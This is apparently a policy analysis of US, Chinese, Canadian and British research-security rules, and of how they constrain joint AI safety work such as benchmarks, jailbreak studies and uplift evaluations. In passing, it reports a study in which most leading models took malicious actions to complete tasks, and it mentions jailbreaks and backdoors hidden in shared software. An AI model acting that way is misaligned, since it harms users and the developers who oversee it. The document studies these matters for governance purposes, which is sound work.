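The present system began with a presidential memorandum, NSPM-33, issued in January 2021 while prosecutions were still under way. It told agencies to standardize what researchers must disclose about foreign posts and funding. Georgia Tech warns its staff on its *Foreign Influence* page that they can lose future grants if they fail to disclose. The memorandum also requires a research-security programme at any institution that receives more than $50 million a year in federal science funding. COGR, an association of research universities, recorded that the cybersecurity standards and the training on foreign travel were still unfinished in May 2025.

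Separate rules cover "malign" foreign talent programmes, recruitment schemes that pay scientists and ask them, for example, to hide the arrangement. According to Marshall University's *NSF Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program (MFTRP) Certification Requirements*, lead researchers on newer grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic computer science, must certify every year that they belong to no such programme.

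Blacklists, unlike disclosure rules, do not let an agency judge a relationship for itself. The Pentagon keeps a list of foreign institutions it considers a risk to American research, called the Section 1286 list after the part of a defence law that created it. In July 2026 the list grew to 130 institutions, 88 of them in mainland China. *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026) reports that it now includes Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The Pentagon did not publish its evidence against individual institutions. Researchers with Pentagon funding may not collaborate with listed institutions or use their equipment.

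According to the Association of American Universities, the defence act for fiscal 2025 prohibits Pentagon funding to universities that do fundamental research with listed institutions. Read literally, the provision could endanger an uninvolved engineering department's Pentagon grants because of one professor's project with Fudan, even if the Pentagon paid nothing towards that project.

On 17 August 2026 the Pentagon told 30 universities to review their partnerships and end the problematic ones within two weeks or lose funding. An American official told the Associated Press that the universities included Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins (ABC News' *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026)). Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. Spreitzer said the council had helped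 develop the first list of institutions, and most of its members had since moved away from those institutions. Spreitzer also worried that universities might have to answer for partnerships that predated the list.

*Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports that all 30 complied, ending more than 80 relationships, including some with partners that were not on the list. The Pentagon praised seven universities for acting quickly, including the University of Southern California, where one co-author of the Peking University alignment survey worked. It has not said what the relationships were, so outsiders can't tell whether any involved AI safety. Still, the terminations beyond the list suggest that universities give up permitted work when the penalty for a mistake is large and the benefit goes mostly to one professor.

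NSF is moving in the same direction. According to Ohio State University's summary, the agency announced in a letter of 8 July 2026 that its money could no longer support collaborations with institutions on 12 government lists. Project leaders also could not hold a post at a listed institution, or take research support from one, while they had an NSF award. SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* relays a news report that the lists cover nearly all Chinese research institutions. NSF planned to apply the ban in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, but the letter did not settle important details, including what would count as collaboration.

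### The SAFE Research Act and its successor

John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has pressed for a single government-wide ban. The committee has supported this with reports on joint papers. Its September 2025 report, *Fox in the Henhouse*, found more than 1,400 papers in two years that acknowledged Pentagon support and had Chinese partners. More than half of the papers involved institutions tied to China's defence industry. The full value of the related grants was over $2.5 billion, but they also paid for a great deal of other research, so the total is a poor measure of spending on joint work.

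Moolenaar's first bill, the SAFE Research Act, would have restricted funding by researcher rather than by project. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025) would have barred agencies from funding researchers who were affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" or whose collaborators were. An American with a Chinese co-author on one unfunded paper might therefore have lost a grant for unrelated work. The House passed the act in September 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. BioCentury's *House passes bill that would end most U.S.-China academic research collaborations* (2025) cites a study the act would have stopped, in which the US National Cancer Institute and Chinese universities analysed data from 8,575 tumours.

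The Senate's version of the defence bill did not contain the act, and negotiators left it out of the final text that December. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) names the American Physical Society and university groups among the act's opponents. AIP also reported a letter in which the universities argued that the Pentagon's existing review of each project let Americans keep working in fields where China was ahead. They added that agencies were cutting the staff who would have to carry out new rules.

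In May 2026 Moolenaar introduced a narrower replacement, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (SIRA Act; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would prohibit using any federal research money for collaboration with an institution on a government restricted list, or with an "individual associated with" one. Collaboration includes co-authorship, sharing data or software, and supervising students together. The bill applies to activities under the federal award, so a professor could in principle keep a privately funded project with a listed university. It does not define "associated", so the term might or might not include a visiting student or a former employee.

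An agency could waive the ban if a collaboration served national security, or if it was essential to a clearly defined purpose and there was no other reasonable way to achieve it. Safety researchers would struggle to meet the second condition. For example, a team that wanted Chinese-language prompts for a benchmark could hire Chinese speakers in the United States, even if a partner in China would write better prompts.

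The bill had gone to the House science committee by late May, and Moolenaar was still asking Congress to pass it when the audit results came out in October (Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026)). By then, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) had compared the defence bills that the full House and a Senate committee had each passed. Legislation of this kind had included the SAFE Act a year earlier. Tighter controls also have Democratic support. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, told a committee hearing that China's military must not be able to exploit American research on "sensitive AI" (GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*).

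In December 2024, the United States and China renewed their agreement on science and technology, first signed in 1979. They added terms on reciprocity, data and dispute settlement, which the Quincy Institute regards as a possible model for safer cooperation. The State Department said at the time that the agreement covered only basic research and would not support work on critical and emerging technologies, which by the US definition include AI. The agreement therefore offers safety researchers little more than a sign that scientific contact remains legal.

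### A benchmark proposal under review

Suppose a computer scientist at a university in Illinois wants $600,000 from NSF to build a benchmark of 2,000 harmful requests in English and Chinese. A colleague at Fudan would write the Chinese requests, another at Tsinghua would check the scoring, and a Fudan student would spend six months in Illinois.

The applicant first discloses every outside post and source of support, including unpaid posts such as an honorary professorship in Shanghai. Omitting the professorship could later look like concealment, even if it would not have affected the award.

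The university's research-security office then checks the partners. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *General Research Security Requirements* tells staff not to search the 12 lists themselves, because the lists change often and include famous universities. Its examples of such universities include Beihang University, whose researchers helped build MultiTrust, and the Harbin Institute of Technology, which led the *MPO* jailbreak defence. Fudan is on the Pentagon's list, and NSF says it is following the Pentagon's approach, so the office would almost certainly object to it.

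Tsinghua is a harder case. It was not on the July list, but the Russian state outlet Sputnik, citing Reuters, reported that Moolenaar asked the Pentagon in October to add it and dozens of other Chinese universities. An office that approved work with Tsinghua in September might have to reverse its decision in the middle of a three-year grant.

| Source of money | Fudan partner | Tsinghua partner |
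|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Barred | Possible after a risk review |
| NSF, under the announced policy | Almost certainly barred | Possible if no other list includes Tsinghua |
| Private foundation | Possible, but could put the university's Pentagon funding at risk | Possible |

If the applicant drops Fudan and keeps Tsinghua, the office still has to decide what the team may share. RPI treats it as collaboration when a restricted institution receives unpublished results, data or software through joint research. The finished benchmark is less of a problem because anyone at Fudan can download and use it once the team has put it online. The rules would still stop Fudan from improving the prompts.

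If the Fudan colleague had written 200 prompts before the grant began, naming them as an author might break the rule, but leaving them off the paper would be dishonest. RPI expects such authorship questions to need case-by-case review and advises researchers to ask before they submit.

The university must also certify that it has complied. Steptoe's *New NSF policy on collaborations with restricted entities raises significant compliance risks* warns of liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. If a court treated the entire $600,000 as a loss, the university could owe $1.8 million plus penalties. A cautious office may well tell the professor to do the work without either partner, and no database would record the lost collaboration.

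### Canada and the United Kingdom

Since May 2024, Canada's federal agencies won't fund a project that aims to advance a listed sensitive technology if any of its researchers is affiliated with, or supported by, one of roughly 100 named foreign institutions, most of them Chinese. A Canadian seismologist could work with a named university on earthquakes, but the benchmark would probably count as machine learning, which is on the sensitive list with no exemption for safety research.

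The British government created a team to advise universities in 2021 and generally leaves the choice of partner to the universities. It also vets many foreign researchers before they can study or work in sensitive subjects.

### Secrets and open research

Documented cases support the concern behind these rules. Olsen cited four espionage prosecutions in which China had targeted Americans connected to the intelligence services, as well as thefts of semiconductor technology and specially developed seeds from companies. Moolenaar's committee released more than 700 pages of investigative files from NSF's inspector general with its October 2026 report. The files document undisclosed posts, Chinese salaries and false grant disclosures, in some cases over several years and at more than one institution, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research*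 (2026). Because the committee chose which files to release, they can't show how common such conduct is, but they do show that universities have missed it.

Undisclosed appointments matter even when the research is open. A professor paid by two governments for the same months of work has cheated at least one of them, and a funder can't judge a conflict of interest it doesn't know about. Disclosure rules address both problems directly.

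A ban on named partners is harder to justify for most of the work in this field. Researchers who build a safety benchmark intend to publish it, and it is useful only if they do. A partner at Fudan would see the prompts a few months before everyone else. TrustLLM and BabelSafe didn't need classified data, export-controlled equipment or access to a company's unreleased model. The thefts Olsen described came from companies and intelligence work rather than from papers of this kind.

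Even when the results are published openly, working together passes on skills that never appear in a paper, such as how to train a large model without the run failing. Some safety work is dangerous to share before publication, or at all, for example tested questions about making pathogens or a jailbreak that no developer has fixed. Bucknall and colleagues classify safety topics by these risks, whereas the American lists name institutions. Under the lists, a professor at Illinois cannot use Pentagon money to write a test of chatbot refusals with Fudan, but can share a more sensitive method with a Chinese company that no list includes yet.

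## Chinese rules on data, technology export and publication

The Chinese rules that apply to joint safety projects mostly restrict what may leave the country (data, certain technologies and undisclosed software flaws), whereas American research-security rules mostly restrict whom a professor may work with. The Chinese rules apply in much the same way whether the foreign partner is in Germany or the United States. Hong Kong also counts as abroad for data transfers, so a team from Peking University and HKUST has to follow the data rules even if it has no Western member.

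### Sending data abroad

The Data Security Law, in force since 1 September 2021, ranks data by the harm their misuse could do to the country. The top rank, core data, covers national security, the lifelines of the economy and major public interests. The next rank is important data, and ministries and regional governments decide which data qualify. Anyone sending important data abroad must first pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

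The Personal Information Protection Law took effect on 1 November 2021. It covers any recorded information about an identifiable person and exempts anonymized data only if nobody can restore the identities. To send personal data abroad, an institution generally had to pass the regulator's assessment, sign the regulator's standard contract with the recipient, or obtain a certificate from an approved body. There was no general minimum number of people, so even a spreadsheet about ten volunteers normally needed one of the three.

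The regulator relaxed this on 22 March 2024 with its Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows. Sensitive data include health, religion, finances, precise location and anything about a child under 14.

| Personal data sent abroad since 1 January of the same year | What the sender needs |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000 people, nothing sensitive | None of the three |
| 100,000 to 1 million people, nothing sensitive | Standard contract or certificate |
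| Sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certificate |
| More than 1 million people, or sensitive data on 10,000 or more | Government assessment |

Operators of critical infrastructure face stricter thresholds than these. The thresholds apply to everything an institution sends abroad in the year, so a benchmark team shares its allowance with the rest of its university. Even for transfers in the first row, the sender must tell the people whose data is being sent who will receive it, obtain their separate consent where consent is the legal basis, and assess the risks to them.

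Two other changes help researchers. An institution may treat its data as ordinary unless the authorities have told it, or announced publicly, that the data are important. Data from academic cooperation can also go abroad without any of the three procedures if they contain no personal or important data. Most of the benchmarks in earlier sections would qualify for this exemption, because researchers wrote or translated the prompts themselves. The data laws matter more for the human ratings used in RLHF and for studies of what users type into a chatbot.

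### The export controls of October 2026

China has kept a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001. Exporters may not send prohibited technologies abroad, and they need a licence for restricted ones. In 2020, when the first Trump administration wanted TikTok's Chinese owner to give up the video app, China added algorithms that recommend content to users to the catalogue. This gave the Chinese government a say over any sale of TikTok.

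On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies subject to export restrictions (商务部, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November. The restrictions take effect only when the ministries publish a final catalogue, but a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies began on 16 October.

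China's proposed rules would prohibit the export of models trained on core data and of high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, by the magazine writer 荣 (2026), gives the fullest account of the numerical limits.

| Technology | Proposed status | When it applies |
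|---|---|---|
| Models trained on core data | Prohibited | Any size |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited | – |
| Models trained on important data | Restricted | Any size |
| Core technology of large models | Restricted | At least $10^{26}$ computing operations, or 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten best |
| Planning by agents | Restricted | Chains of 20 or more subtasks, with 80% accuracy in dividing the task and 90% success on the parts |
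| Teams of agents | Restricted | 60 or more working at once, with limits on speed and consistency |
| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | Restricted | – |

A large model is subject to export control if it meets any one of the conditions. According to 荣, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The ranking condition is awkward for exporters because a model can enter or leave the top ten without changing, and leaderboards disagree.

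Two of the proposed entries come close to safety research and could block the export of safety tests. To test whether a model can write malware, a laboratory has to build something that gets the model to try, and a red team that automates its search for weaknesses may be doing AI-assisted flaw discovery. The commerce ministry's spokesperson gave safety reasons for the controls, saying that attackers could use the malware technology against critical infrastructure or to evade national defences, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control.

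### Open weights, papers and access over the internet

The draft exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers, but not technology that is about to become public. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is therefore outside the controls despite its ranking, because anyone can download its full weights, while a closed model such as ERNIE 5.0 is not exempt.

A company that wants to open-source a restricted model next month would need only an automatic licence. 财新's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) makes the same distinction between past and future releases. The spokesperson described the automatic procedure as almost the same as exporting on filing, and said it also applies to joint research and development "using overseas resources" and to work on international standards. The "overseas resources" wording should cover a project that runs on a European partner's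 computers, but it is less clear whether it covers one in which the partner contributes only ideas.

Under the draft, installing a full restricted model on a customer's computers abroad is a technology export. Selling access to the model through an API, an app or a website is not, and neither is putting a lightweight version on users' devices. If the company installs the full model on its own overseas cloud, it can use the automatic licence.

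It is not entirely clear whether the rules cover new academic papers. The exemption covers technology that papers have already made public, and the spokesperson's list of automatic licences mentions open-sourcing but not first publication. If a group in Hangzhou discovered a better way to coordinate 60 agents and submitted it to NeurIPS, the method would still be unpublished when foreign reviewers received the manuscript, so on a strict reading the exemption would not apply. However, the temporary registration rules apply to sales of technology, licences for its use abroad and changes to foreign ownership, which suggests that they do not cover an ordinary paper. The ministry can add cases by notice.

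To register, an exporter must name the recipient and country, describe the technology and its purpose, and estimate its value. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, which is easier for a large company with lawyers than for a doctoral student.

### How analysts read the draft

Chinese commentary has stressed how much the draft still allows. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an explainer from an account affiliated with state media, reports that within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing. Two lawyers at the Dacheng firm who had taken part in the consultations said that officials adjusted the technical limits between drafts as the industry advanced, but the lawyers still wanted clearer instructions on how to comply.

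荣 puts more weight on control, and describes the policy as the start of a phase that puts "technological sovereignty" first. The background is the case of Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China. It moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks and blocked the sale in April 2026. Manus announced in August that it was independent again. A State Council regulation on outbound investment, in force since July, now covers the movement of companies and their shares, and the catalogue would cover the technology.

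Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad of Concordia AI conclude in the title of Brief 31 of the newsletter AI Safety in China, dated 29 October, that the controls are "not the end of open weight". Catherine Thorbecke takes a similar but warier view in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), arguing that Beijing is not cutting off the flow of models but is making clear that it could. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the proposal as part of the competition with Washington.

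These readings are compatible. An automatic licence lets a release go ahead, but it also gives the government advance notice and creates a category that officials could later make less automatic. Officials also have reasons to leave it as it is. In August, two months before the draft, Graham Webster argued in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that open models win China goodwill abroad, help start-ups attract investors and staff, and undercut expensive American products. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, published the same month, expected a graded system that would weigh such benefits against security risks, and the draft looks much like that system.

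The ministry says the catalogue targets no country, but promises extra help with exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026. A European partner would benefit only if its country had joined, and the promise covers capacity building, technology sharing and rule-making rather than research as such.

### Reporting software flaws

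China's rules on security vulnerabilities took effect on the same day as the Data Security Law. Three ministries and agencies issued them for "network products", a term that includes hardware and software. A company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers who find a flaw may not publish it before the company has a fix, unless they first go through the company and the authorities. They also may not distribute tools made for exploiting it. Another clause, which bears directly on joint research, bars anyone from sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's maker.

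Under the exception, a researcher in Beijing who finds a flaw in Meta's software may tell Meta. If the flaw is in DeepSeek's software, the researcher may tell DeepSeek but not a co-author in Munich.

It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under the rules, which date from 2021, before ChatGPT, and neither mention AI models nor define a vulnerability. A chatbot is software, and a jailbreak gets around one of its protections, so a cautious lawyer could reasonably say yes. But the rules are written for defects that the maker can patch, whereas a jailbreak exploits the general way a model responds to language and may work on a dozen unrelated models. The answer probably depends on what the attack does. A hidden instruction that makes an agent send a user's files to a stranger looks much more like a security flaw than a role-play prompt that produces a rude poem.

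Regulators so far appear to tolerate at least the first kind. CSSBench, by researchers in Singapore and mainland China, published prompts that defeated Chinese models, and nobody has reported a penalty. This is weak evidence about the law, since regulators may not have looked at the paper.

Chinese regulators did act over a conventional software flaw. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe weakness in Log4j, open-source software used around the world, and told the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry learned of the flaw from others about two weeks later. It then suspended the cloud business for six months from a partnership for sharing information on threats. The rules allowed Alibaba to tell the foundation, but the ministry complained that the company had been slow to report the flaw to the ministry as well. The case still gives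 company laboratories a reason to consult lawyers before sending a jailbreak to anyone abroad.

### Reviews before research and before publication

Since April 2026, Chinese universities, research institutes and companies have had to submit AI projects to an ethics committee before starting them. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) explains that an earlier draft required committees only "where conditions permit", and that the final text dropped that phrase. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by outside experts. Western universities have comparable committees for research on people, but the Chinese measures cover AI projects more broadly. A joint team would have to allow time for these reviews.

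A general rule in the State Council's 2018 measures on scientific data comes close to requiring a review of the finished paper. Authors who must submit government-funded data to a foreign journal have to give the data to their own institution first. The institution then has a chance to object, although the rule's purpose is to keep the data, not to approve the conclusions. China's secrecy law also gives institutions a reason to check papers for state secrets.

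The clearest example of political review comes from research on the origin of the coronavirus. In April 2020 CNN reported that two Chinese universities, one of them Fudan, had posted and then removed notices requiring papers on the subject to be approved by central government officials before submission. The notices are good evidence that Beijing can impose such a review on a subject when it wants to. No comparable notice on AI safety has become public.

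Chinese groups publish findings that Chinese companies might dislike. Researchers at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the state-owned operator China Mobile put ten leading models in situations where only a malicious act would complete the task. AI Safety in China reports that eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65% of the time. The same issue lists a paper on jailbreak defences from the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the military. Concordia AI's database had more than 700 Chinese technical safety papers by November 2025. These publications make a general approval requirement for safety papers unlikely, but they don't rule out selective censorship, because a paper that a university stopped would not be in the database.

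### Travel

Chinese law lets the government stop citizens from leaving the country if it decides they might endanger national security, and it doesn't have to publish a list of the people it stops. Staff at public universities also commonly need their employer's permission for work trips abroad.

The main evidence of limits specific to AI is a Wall Street Journal report from the end of February 2025, based on unnamed sources. It said that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers, as guidance rather than a formal ban, to avoid the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information or that the Americans might detain an executive to gain leverage. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials on their return. Two weeks later The Information, a technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees could not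 travel freely and that the company's parent was holding their passports.

Both accounts are plausible, but neither rests on a published document. They concern people with commercial secrets more than academics. Mainland researchers still contributed to the first Singapore Consensus that April, but none came from a company. Either travel advice or a lack of interest might explain the absence of company staff, who did take part the next year.

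### Three files for a partner in Munich

Suppose a university in Shanghai works with one in Munich on making a Chinese chatbot safer. The Shanghai team asks 5,000 Chinese users to compare pairs of answers, trains a reward model on 40,000 comparisons, and finds 300 jailbreaks that work on the chatbot. The Munich team wants the comparison data, the reward model and the jailbreaks.

The ratings are personal data if each row carries a user's name or account number. With only 5,000 users, the Shanghai university needs no assessment, contract or certificate, provided its other transfers don't bring the total to 100,000 people. It does need the users' agreement to send their data to Munich. If 200 of the users mention an illness in their questions, the file also contains sensitive data, and the university must sign the standard contract with Munich or get a certificate. Removing those conversations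 is easier. Keeping the file in Shanghai and giving Munich a login would not avoid these rules, because the regulator counts remote access from abroad as a transfer.

If the team removes the identities so that nobody could recover them, the file is no longer personal data and the team can send it abroad as ordinary academic material. This is hard with free text because, for example, a question about a rare disease at a named factory may identify the person who asked it.

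For the reward model, the team can estimate the training computation with a common rule of thumb:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. If the team starts from an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters that its developer trained on 36 trillion tokens, the total is $6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.6 \times 10^{13})$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$, which is under 2% of the proposed limit. At 1,000 tokens per comparison, the team's own training adds about $1.9 \times 10^{18}$ operations, roughly a millionth of that total. The model has 0.4% of the parameters that would trigger control and will not rank in any top ten. The team can send it to Munich freely unless the ratings turn out to be important or core data, in which case the model's size is irrelevant.

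The answer changes if the team adapts Kimi K3 instead. The original weights are public, but the adapted weights are new and the model has more than 2 trillion parameters. Sending them privately to the Munich partner appears to count as licensing restricted technology for use abroad. While the temporary rules last, the Shanghai partner should register the transfer. Under the final catalogue as drafted, the transfer would need a licence, probably an automatic one if the work counts as joint research using overseas resources. Posting the weights publicly would also get an automatic licence, and letting the Munich partner query the model over the internet would need none. The draft therefore makes publishing a model no harder than sharing it with one trusted colleague, even though publishing should be harder when the model is dangerous to release.

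The jailbreaks are the hardest to share. The Shanghai team can report them to the chatbot's maker at once. It can also tell the Munich team how many attacks worked and in which categories, since those figures don't show how to repeat an attack. But if jailbreaks count as vulnerabilities, sending the 300 prompts before the maker has dealt with them would break the vulnerability rules. Waiting is safe, but a maker may never fix a jailbreak completely, so the team might wait for years.

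| Item | Free to send | Needs a procedure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Truly anonymous data; ordinary personal data on 5,000 people, with notice and consent | Sensitive data | Whether free text is ever anonymous |
| Model | 8 billion parameters, ordinary data | An adapted model of over 2 trillion parameters | What "using overseas resources" requires |
| Jailbreaks | Success rates; prompts already public | Early publication, if the rules apply | Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability |

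The Munich group can avoid the last problem if the chatbot's weights are public. It can download them and look for jailbreaks itself, so no undisclosed flaw leaves China. The Shanghai group can do the same work separately and compare results after both groups publish. But the groups then lose the chance to learn from each other's failed attempts during the research.

### Documented effects on joint research

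There is no documented case of a Chinese rule stopping a joint AI safety project. The nearest examples come from other kinds of research. In 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, cited the rules on data transfers when it cut off foreign universities' access to some collections, including dissertations and conference papers. Western scholars of China had used this material for years.

In 2024, the journal Science reported that several large European research funders had paused joint programmes with the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which had helped pay for Tsinghua's winning entries in 2017. No regulator had ordered the pause. The funders stopped because they were unsure whether Chinese data law would let European scientists access data from the funded projects.

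Safety researchers may have made similar choices without saying so. To fit the rules, a team might leave real users' conversations out of its plan, or test an American chatbot because reporting flaws in a Chinese one is complicated. Its paper would rarely mention the change. The projects in earlier sections used public prompts, open weights and published data, which Chinese law restricts least. These are also cheap and convenient, so the law may not be why researchers chose them.

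## The dispute over which safety topics rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues sort joint projects by topic, rather than by partner or by what is sent across a border, and ask what a rival could gain from working on each topic. The conference record lists 21 authors, all at Western institutions, and the full text adds Yoshua Bengio. Two authors worked at the Safe AI Forum, which organizes dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, so they had some interest in finding topics that rivals could share.

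### Four risks and four research areas

Joint safety work can make AI more capable everywhere, which is unwelcome to a country that wants those gains for itself. It can also help the weaker side catch up. In a hypothetical example, the leading country's best model scores 80 on a test, its rival's scores 70, and a safety technique adds 5 points to any model that lacks it. If the technique is new to both, the scores rise to 85 and 75 and the gap stays at 10. If the leader already uses it, only the rival gains and the gap shrinks to 5. Bucknall and colleagues count the overall rise in capability and the narrowing of the gap as separate risks, and a government might well accept one and refuse the other.

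A project can also expose secrets that aren't about AI. Researchers estimating the damage an AI-driven cyberattack would do to a country's networks, for example, need to know where those networks are weak. Finally, a partner can use the project to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues grade four research areas against these risks.

| Research area | Better AI for everyone | Better AI for the rival | Exposed secrets | Chance to do harm |
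|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. The result seldom helps anyone build a better model, and the partners can limit the checks to properties they all already know about. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Still, an inspector in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and a partner might build a flaw into the verification tools that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues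 suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a rule for what a developer does when a model crosses a danger threshold. They mostly record what everyone already knows, so there is little to leak. The main risk is political, because governments and companies have long used standard-setting to favour themselves.

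Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster built for safety experiments can also train a harmful model. Evaluations are risky partly because testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and those methods also work outside the test. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.

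The grades cover only risks. Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits to later research, and they don't advise rivals to avoid evaluations. Joint research has concentrated on the area they consider harder. Most of the joint experiments in earlier sections are evaluations, attacks or defences, and none is about verifying a claim between governments. This is probably because two professors can build a benchmark with little more than API access, while checking how much computing power a company used requires help from chip makers and data centres.

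Verification is also less mature than its high ratings might suggest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, notes that researchers have yet to examine many implementation questions in detail. The nuclear precedent also calls for caution. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations, with the Soviet Union. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. According to research by Jeffrey Ding, summarized in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), more complex nuclear safety technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust. Tamper-proof monitoring hardware for AI chips is probably closer to the complex kind.

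Still, verification appeals even to people who want to keep China out of advanced AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led alliance to develop frontier models without China and suggests that the alliance could become the main site for arms-control-style monitoring.

### Why RLHF is hard to classify

The human comparisons used in RLHF can teach a model to refuse to help with a poisoning and also to explain a tax form clearly. Bucknall and colleagues call such a performance gain from safety work a capability externality.

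The work they cite for it comes from the Peking University group, whose method separates judgements of helpfulness from judgements of harm. In principle, rivals could use such a method to share only the data on harm. That would reduce the problem but not remove it, because safety can make a model easier to sell even if it doesn't make it more capable. A bank or hospital, for example, is more likely to buy a chatbot that doesn't give dangerous advice.

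The citation also shows that Chinese researchers were improving RLHF themselves by 2023. A joint project on a published method would mainly add unwritten know-how, and very little of it if both sides have used the method for years.

### Three projects judged by the four risks

Bucknall and colleagues grade whole research areas rather than individual projects. The grades below extend their reasoning to three kinds of work, and the most dangerous work receives a grade above "moderate", the highest they gave.

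| Risk | Literature survey | Jailbreak study | Biological weapons test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better AI for everyone | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate |
| Better AI for the rival | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Moderate |
| Exposed secrets | Minimal | Minimal | High |
| Chance to do harm | Minimal | Moderate | High |
| Judgement | Share | Share with conditions | Share the design, not the questions |

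Bucknall and colleagues place literature reviews under protocols. A survey like the one from Peking University is about as safe as joint research gets, because anyone can read its sources. It would be less safe if it included unpublished results or gathered scattered information about a weapon in one place, since such a collection can be more dangerous than any of its sources.

A partner in a jailbreak study of public chatbots learns little that a determined hobbyist couldn't discover. The main danger is the period when both teams have a working attack and the developer has no defence. The teams can warn the developer first and avoid requests whose answers could cause mass casualties, but warnings don't help much once people have downloaded an open-weight model. The project would need much tighter limits if it produced a program that broke most models automatically, attacked agents connected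 to real systems, or used an unreleased model supplied by one partner.

The biological case is different because the test itself contains dangerous knowledge. One design is an uplift study, which measures how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could do without it. Suppose 40 volunteers attempt a written task with the internet alone, and another 40 attempt it with the internet and a model. If 6 people in the first group and 14 in the second succeed, the uplift is 20 percentage points, from 15% to 35%. To grade the answers, specialists need a key that describes what a correct answer contains. A hostile partner could use the key directly, or use the test to measure progress towards a model that helps with weapons.

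Rivals should therefore keep the questions and answer key private. They can share the design, the number of volunteers, the level of uplift that would delay a release, and the result. But a 20-point result means different things on an easy test and a hard one, so both sides would also need to set the same harmless task, such as planning a routine laboratory procedure, to compare their volunteers and scoring.

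Better technology could change this judgement. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of secure evaluation environments that keep test data private. If such a system also hid the model's parameters from the tester, a Chinese laboratory could run an American test without either side seeing the other's secrets. Casper and Mindermann warn that some developers are close to releasing open-weight models for which tests may no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, and they list uplift studies among the shared research priorities. This makes it more dangerous not to know what the models can do, but sharing the test answers is still as risky as before.

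### Military and police links

Critics of cooperation object that a list of safe topics is of little use if the partner isn't safe to work with. The most detailed evidence comes from *AI entanglements*, published in 2023 by the German think tank MERICS. It covers 36,951 AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with authors in both Europe and China. Of these, 16,386 (44%) had a co-author at a Chinese institution that the military controlled or had close ties to.

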